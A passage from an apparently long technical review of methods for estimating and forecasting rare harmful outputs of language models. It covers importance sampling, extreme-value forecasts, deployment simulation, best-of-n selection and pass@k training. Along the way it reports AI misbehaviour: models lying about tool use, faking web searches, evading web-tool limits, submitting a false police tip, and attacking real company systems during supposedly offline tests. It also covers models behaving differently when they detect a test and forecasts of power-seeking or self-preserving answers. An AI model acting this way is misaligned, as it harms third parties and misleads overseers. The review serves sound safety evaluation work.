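But if the true rate were one in a million, an error rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce far more false positives than true ones. *The First Positive* examines the same problem in medicine, using a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000 and a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. If the test's real false-positive rate were 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of people who tested positive would have the condition. Missing some true cases has much less effect on this figure, which would fall only to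 4.5% if the test also missed a tenth of them.

The judge's threshold also discards information about severity. One answer that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal, then gave general steps for making one. It counted the same as complete and accurate instructions would have.

Estimates of very small rates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with rates from 10,000 direct samples, which can't show a nonzero rate below 1 in 10,000, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful outputs. Even for a rate of 1 in 1,000, that many samples give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. They had no such check for their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Yang and colleagues calculate that checking a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion direct samples.

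They avoid this by estimating the probability that a chosen token appears somewhere in the output, which they can calculate precisely by adding up the model's next-token probabilities over ordinary samples. Their method trains the proposal's weights. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. But the estimates were coarse. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for these events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The appearance of a chosen token is also much easier to define than a harmful answer.

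A developer who has the model's weights can use these methods, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use the version by Angell and colleagues. They tested it only on single questions, with models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. For conversations, they propose simulating the user's replies, which would make the estimate also depend on the simulated user.

### Random prompts instead of random answers

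Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already stated a related problem, which they called low-probability estimation. In their version, the prompt is random and the model always gives its most probable output. The aim is to estimate

P( M(x) = t ), with x drawn from a stated distribution

where M(x) is the token the model produces after prompt x and t is a chosen rare token. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and let the answer vary. A complete measure of risk would need both, since users send different prompts and the model can answer each in many ways.

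Wu and Hilton used very small models of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Python code or English words. For each kind of prompt, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true probabilities with about 4 billion samples, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produce the token, gave the best estimates. A more unusual approach estimated the probability without finding any such prompt. One such method splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Its estimates were worse than those from importance sampling but better than those from direct sampling.

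Wu and Hilton still consider this approach promising because it can be easy to estimate how likely an output is even when finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

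*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), returned to the same test and found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. The search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, where the scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the formula with one that can score a zero.

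They also proposed a method that approaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event, for instance, can be split into six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. This method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations, which tends to overestimate. But Wu and Hilton's method did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily, so an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer it despite its larger average error.

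*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for estimating how often rare outputs occur and studying what they are like. Its method reaches unusual outputs by making repeated small changes to whole outputs. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced any of them.

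### When a rare output matters

The expected harm from a rare output is its probability times its severity times the number of uses. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so a behavior that occurred once in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day. For a single prompt, the number of uses is how often people send that prompt. Forecasts for all users must also account for rates that differ between prompts.

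The worse a policy's rare disaster, the more testing the policy needs. The gambling policy beats the steady one on average if its disaster, worth −5,000, happens less than once in 5,001 answers. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 answers without a disaster. If the disaster were worth −5 million, it would take about 15 million.

The number of uses doesn't change which policy has the higher expected value per answer, because it multiplies both values equally. The number of uses matters more when a harm is irreversible. If a chatbot gives a rude reply, the developer can apologize and correct the model, which limits the total damage. Yang and colleagues are concerned with agents that might delete a company's database, leak private data or make an irreversible payment. An agent that wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 sessions may ruin a business that has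 no backups, though it would only be a nuisance to one that does.

A person who sends a request once has probability p of getting a harmful answer, but someone who wants one can keep asking until it appears. If the answer contains dangerous information, one success may be enough, because the person can save and share it. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore more relevant to determined misuse than to ordinary conversations, assuming the provider doesn't stop repeated attempts.

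Some behaviors may be so catastrophic that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Wu and Hilton argue that training can't be relied on to make such behaviors rare enough, since a system may process far more inputs in use than in training. Direct testing has a similar limit. To keep the chance of any occurrence in a million uses below 1%, the rate must be below about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 300 million samples with no occurrences, which is 300 times the number of uses.

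## Predicting rare failures across a deployment

Let p(x) be the probability that the policy gives a harmful output to prompt x. The average of p(x) over the prompts a deployed system receives determines how many harmful outputs to expect. The highest p(x) among the next million prompts, which can be far above the average, is the probability that the worst of those prompts produces a harmful output.

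Two policies can both fail once in a million messages on average but differ in which prompts they fail on. An even policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt, while a brittle policy always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest. If prompts arrive independently, either policy has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million messages, so counting failures in ordinary traffic would not distinguish them. But anyone who finds a prompt that the brittle policy fails on can make it fail every time and post the prompt online.

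The two policies also behave differently under testing. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The even policy would fail about ten times in those ten million answers. The brittle policy would almost certainly not fail at all, because there is a 99.9% chance that the test set doesn't include a bad prompt. Drawing more answers to the same prompts wouldn't help. The developer needs more prompts, or some way to predict how the policy would respond to untested ones.

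### A straight line through the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) attempt that prediction in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call p(x) the elicitation probability of a query. If a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful output, they cannot extrapolate from the count of harmful outputs. But elicitation probabilities still differ from query to query, and the rate at which the highest ones rise as the test grows gives some indication of what a larger set would contain.

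They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

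All three depend heavily on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives an estimate of Q(100) and a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but no direct estimate of Q(100,000).

To get further, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel shape, applies once they have converted each probability into a score:

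ψ = −log(−log p)

With a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line in ψ. By definition, a fraction 1/n of queries reach Q(n), so the score of Q(n) rises in a straight line with log n:

ψ(n) = c + d · log n

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the size of the deployment and convert the result back to a probability. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

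−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵈ

where C is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries puts Q(100) at 1 in 100 million and Q(1,000) at 1 in a million. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Extending the line gives the last three rows:

| Queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst query in n |
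|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the worst query in the test had come out at 1 in 10 million, the line through the two points would put the worst query in a million at about 1 in 49,000, more than 140 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

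The method also assumes that the worst queries in a deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. It would fail completely on the brittle policy, whose bad prompts have nothing in common with the rest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves.

### How well the line held

In their main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team computed the probability that a model would answer each query with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. These larger sets represented deployments and were 10 to 900 times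 the size of the tests.

They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was off by a factor of 10:

| Forecast | Gumbel line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

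An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so a minority of very bad misses accounts for much of the average error. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10.

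The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

For aggregate risk, the simulated deployments went up to 500,000 queries, but the team drew these repeatedly from the same pool of 100,000. The larger deployments therefore contained no query worse than the worst in the pool, so they don't test the line any further out.

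One fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. For the worst query, the forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. Part of this improvement comes from the higher probabilities, since a forecast of 0.4 can be too low by at most a factor of 2.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

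The last set of experiments involved no attacker. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for roles such as a sales or medical assistant. They then measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test has pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

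The experiments cover up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody can easily check. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Replaying real conversations

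OpenAI's Deployment Simulation starts from real traffic instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete what follows.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
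3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have a grading model check every answer for each kind of misbehavior. The fraction it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real answers in the same way and compare.

Rating one answer per conversation gives an estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the failures come from a few prompts that often produce them or from many that rarely do.

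The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about using tools.

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, though not strictly made in advance. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the company's predictions was a factor of 1.5. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 answers, shows the range:

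| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate far below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was three times higher.

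Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that auditing a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have exposed it before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. The test was retrospective and covered a single, fairly common behavior, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

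To find the source of the errors, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the users and the model were the same, any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

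A simple baseline is to forecast that the rates of the behaviors won't change. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better, so the study's main registered hypothesis failed. OpenAI emphasizes the behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, where the simulation was closer on 8 of 11. That comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong on behaviors selected for having changed. A developer also doesn't know in advance which behaviors those will be.

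The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is more informative. Those tests consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, while the usual tests got 7 right.

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the team had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled 5.1% of simulated ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each of six groups of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional evaluations would make its behavior look better than it is.

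### Replaying public conversations

Because outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, predictions from WildChat correctly identified the one that would misbehave less often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

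In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two more models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. For six behaviors connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviors. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages and so offer little opportunity for such failures.

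Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tries to provoke high-stakes misbehavior such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behavior. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common failures. In that case, neither ranking would reveal much about rare ones.

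### Harms below the floor and users who change

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Liu and colleagues cite a volume of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages would occur 12,500 times a day, and a failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million would occur 250 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations would have only a 10% chance of including the rarer failure.

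The lowest rate that an audit can rule out is higher for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues assume that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the audit, and they calculate that auditing 700,000 real conversations could then rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

Lowering the floor by a factor of ten takes ten times as many conversations. To need fewer conversations, Williams and colleagues propose that future versions oversample the ones most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extend Jones and colleagues' line from there. Both approaches depend on old conversations containing prompts similar to the dangerous ones. If a new model can send payments and the old one couldn't, reweighting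 the old conversations won't produce one in which a payment goes wrong. Developers also write or optimize prompts to cause failures, but this doesn't show how often the failures would occur in use.

Users can also change a fixed policy's failure rate by sending different prompts. If people share the brittle policy's bad prompt until it makes up one message in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the average failure rate rises a hundredfold. The even policy's rate would stay the same, because all its prompts are equally risky. Neither forecasting method would predict this increase, since both rely on future prompts resembling past ones.

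Changes in what users asked caused only small errors across the GPT-5 releases, but these were successive versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about a model with very different abilities. The simulation also replaces only one answer, so it can't show how a conversation would develop if the user replied to the new model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but it might help with problems that build up slowly, such as a user's growing reliance on a chatbot that always agrees. The study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and users who had opted out of data sharing, all of which may have different rates of misuse.

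### Finding rare actions in the logs

Developers sometimes learn about a rare action only by searching records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

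The form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it claimed to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic publicly reported the incident 83 days after the tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

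Such a search can be large, as a related and more serious set of cases shows. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first review in July, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. That review missed a group of runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which had gone unnoticed since January.

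Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the rate in the July review. The rate is lower almost entirely because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises.

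Neither rate measures how the models behave once in such a situation. When Anthropic simulated one, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. When Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

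Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. A replay of ordinary chats would probably not have included one either.

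## Showing raters the best of several samples

A rater who sees a random output is rating a sample from the model's policy. Often, though, a developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them with a reward model, and shows or uses only the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, amounts to a new policy, because the probability of each output now depends on the model that wrote it, on n, and on the reward model. A rating of the chosen output reflects all three, so it can be a poor guide to the model on its own.

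### How selection changes the odds

Let F(t) be the chance that a single random output scores t or lower. The best of n independent outputs scores t or lower only if all n of them do, so

P(top score ≤ t) = F(t)ⁿ

Half of all single outputs score below the median, for example, but the best of four does so only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of each particular output y, assuming that no two outputs have the same score:

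πₙ(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that a random output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that none of the n outputs scores higher than y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which y was not sampled.

The KL divergence between this policy and the original has a well-known formula. Give each output a quantile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If scores are continuous, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range under the original policy. Under best-of-n its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ, and the divergence is

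∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a model can produce the same output more than once. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n gives the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include repeats, but it is too high for questions with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

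They also prove that best-of-n beats the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4. The comparison involves n + 1 random outputs, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n has n of them. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n achieves essentially the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence from the original policy, which helps explain its popularity.

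### Hiding a harm or multiplying it

How best-of-n sampling affects rare harms depends on the selector, so it can't be determined from the win rate or the KL divergence. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are harmful and the selector ranks every harmless output above every harmful one. Raters shown the best of four samples then see a harmful output only when all four are harmful, which happens 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time.

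Suppose that one output in 1,000 is harmful and the selector ranks harmful outputs highest, perhaps because dangerous advice looks unusually thorough. With best-of-4, raters see a harmful output whenever at least one of the four samples is harmful, which happens about 0.4% of the time (1 − 0.999⁴).

| Selector, with n = 4 | Model harmful 20% of the time | Model harmful 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
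| Always ranks harm last | 0.16% | 1 in a trillion |
| Scores don't depend on harm | 20% | 0.1% |
| Always ranks harm first | 59% | 0.4% |

A perfect selector can hide a harm from raters almost completely, but a bad one can make it more common than it is in single samples. The harm can become at most n times as common, because raters can see a harmful output only if at least one of the n samples is harmful. With n = 64, a harm that occurs in one in a thousand samples could still appear in about 6% of the outputs raters see.

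The gambling policy is worth −4.0 on its own because of its rare disaster. With best-of-4 sampling, it is worth almost exactly +1 if the selector is perfect and about −19 if the selector ranks the disaster first. A rater who approves of the policy combined with a perfect selector is right, but that approval doesn't apply to the policy without the selector.

Selection also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If raters see 3,000 best-of-4 outputs and no harm, the rule of three puts the rate of harm for best-of-4 below about 1 in 1,000. But if the selector always picks a harmless sample when there is one, up to about 18% of the model's individual samples could be harmful, because 0.18⁴ is about 0.001. With best-of-64, the same record would allow about 90%.

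### WebGPT and the best of 64

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. For each question, their largest model produced 64 answers, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked one. People preferred the picked answer to one written by a human demonstrator 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

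The team also compared the best-of-64 answer with a single answer from the same model, and people preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model held across these comparisons, a single answer would beat the human demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. The better-than-human result therefore applies to the model and selector together, and a company that released the model alone to save the cost of 63 extra answers could not rely on that result.

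Nakano and colleagues were open about showing raters the best of several samples. They call the system a "best-of-64 model" throughout and explain how the selector works. They also print an answer to a randomly chosen question and label it "not cherry-picked", but that answer was the highest-scoring of 64 samples, so it doesn't show what the model usually writes.

Part of the benefit came from the environment, because web searches are unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more sites, and the reward model compared the answers after the searches were done. Selection can therefore filter out answers that suffered from unlucky searches as well as those that were badly written. But the reward model had weaknesses, and Nakano and colleagues warn that training can easily over-optimize it.

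### Training for a selector that comes later

The opposite mismatch arises when people rate single outputs but users receive selected ones. Someone who judges the gambling policy by its average will choose the steady policy instead, even if a reliable selector would have caught nearly every disastrous output.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, train the model with the later selection in mind. They maximize

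P(π after selection beats π₀ after selection) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the reference policy. They prove that ordinary KL-penalized training can find the best policy if it uses a suitably transformed score. In general, that score depends on the policy being sought, so it isn't something a rater could assign by looking at one output.

Their practical method approximates it by first replacing each output's score with u, the fraction of 100 reference outputs that the output beats. For best-of-4, it then uses e¹⁰ᵘ as the reward. Moving an output from the median to the top raises this reward 148 times as much as moving it from the bottom to the median. Training therefore concentrates on producing excellent outputs and does little to prevent terrible ones, which the selector should discard.

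For safety, they instead assume an attacker who draws several outputs and keeps the most harmful. The reward becomes −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ, which rises 148 times as much over the bottom half of the range as over the top half. In tests on conversations and summaries, matching the reward to the way outputs are selected raised the relevant win rates over the best existing methods by up to 3% for helpfulness, 8% for summaries and 5% for resistance to the attacker. A larger AI model judged the outputs, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

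The first step also discards severity, since u depends only on an output's rank. A model trained for best-of-4 is a risky choice for any product that later drops the selector, because training did little to discourage the model's worst outputs.

### Training a model to imitate the winner

Drawing many answers to every question is expensive, so some developers train a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have chosen. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimize

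(1 − w) · KL(πₙ ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ πₙ)

where πₙ is the best-of-n policy and w is usually 0.5. The first part amounts to ordinary training on the selected outputs and pushes the model to cover everything that best-of-n might produce. The second part penalizes outputs that best-of-n would rarely produce. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, using both parts brought the model close to best-of-n by both measures.

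Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the solution to a standard KL-penalized problem. In that problem, the reward is the logarithm of an output's quantile, apart from a small correction for repeated outputs, and β is 1/(n − 1). An output at the first percentile gets −4.6, the median output gets −0.7 and the best gets 0, so this reward discourages bad outputs more than it encourages excellent ones. This is nearly the reverse of InfAlign's reward for best-of-4, because here no selector will remove the bad outputs.

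They imitate best-of-2 repeatedly to avoid drawing many samples at once. The best of two outputs from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original policy, so ten rounds of perfect imitation would equal best-of-1,024. Google DeepMind used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models, and in tests on Gemma 7B it reached higher rewards for a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN also imitates best-of-n, and they report high win rates with little change to other aspects of the outputs.

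If the imitation were perfect, ratings of best-of-n outputs would apply to single outputs from the new model. But imitation is imperfect in practice, and a small overall error can include a large error in how often rare outputs appear. Suppose best-of-4 produces harmful outputs 0.16% of the time and the model trained to imitate it does so 2% of the time, more than 12 times as often. If the two policies otherwise match, this difference adds only about 0.02 to BOND's objective. Imitation also copies the selector's mistakes. If one in a thousand outputs has a harmful flaw and the selector always ranks those outputs first, ten rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-2 would make the flaw appear in 64% of outputs.

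Developers use best-of-n to build preference data too, pairing the top output with a random or the worst one from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. In the cleanest case, where the rejected output is an independent random draw, the learned score is

r(x, y) = log( πₙ(y | x) / π(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

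with π as the policy that wrote the outputs. This score keeps the outputs in the right order, but the gaps reflect how common they are. For the gambling policy and n = 4, the good answer leads the disaster by 20.7 points. If the disaster occurred once in ten answers instead, the lead would shrink to 7.0, and it would be the same whether the disaster was worth −5 or −5 million. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the bottleneck, since a large n makes each comparison clearer but leaves middling outputs underrepresented.

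### Rewarding one success in k attempts

In mathematics and programming, a developer may only need one of several attempts to be correct, because software can find the correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train on this quantity directly. Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, whereas their method transforms the rewards of a whole batch so that the update favors sets of attempts with a high maximum reward. *POPE* (2026) applies the same objective to hard reasoning problems and describes how to estimate it from a batch of attempts at one problem. The estimate is the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include a correct one. If two of eight attempts are correct and k = 4, that chance is 79%.

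The objective shifts effort toward hard problems. With k = 8, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% increases pass@k by 7 percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 points. Walder and Karkhanis report that higher values of k let the model solve more and harder problems, including on task sets where ordinary training stalled.

Pass@k places almost no constraint on failed attempts. A policy that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, whatever it does the other half. This is harmless when the failures are wrong proofs that a checker discards. But if a coding agent deletes a user's files on a failed attempt, succeeding on another attempt doesn't restore them.

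When rewards are graded instead of just right or wrong, the objective becomes the expected maximum of k rewards, or max@k. For k = 1, this is the ordinary expected value, and the gambling policy loses to the steady one. For k = 2, the gambling policy scores +0.995 and wins, because the maximum is low only when both attempts are disasters. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable way to train on max@k, but this doesn't change which policy the objective favors.

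Walder and Karkhanis also reduced k during training, which improved both pass@k and the success rate of single attempts. Once k reaches 1, every attempt counts again. This makes the method safer for a product that gives each user one answer, although a reward for correctness alone still gives all failures the same score.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

Companies can select among whole models as well as among outputs. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and a company can enter several unreleased versions before choosing one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

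A model's measured score depends on both its true standing and luck in the votes, so a company that publishes only the highest of several scores will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

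The researchers' simulation suggested much larger effects, but the paper reports their size inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from bell curves whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also said that the two copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, that any company could test variants, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

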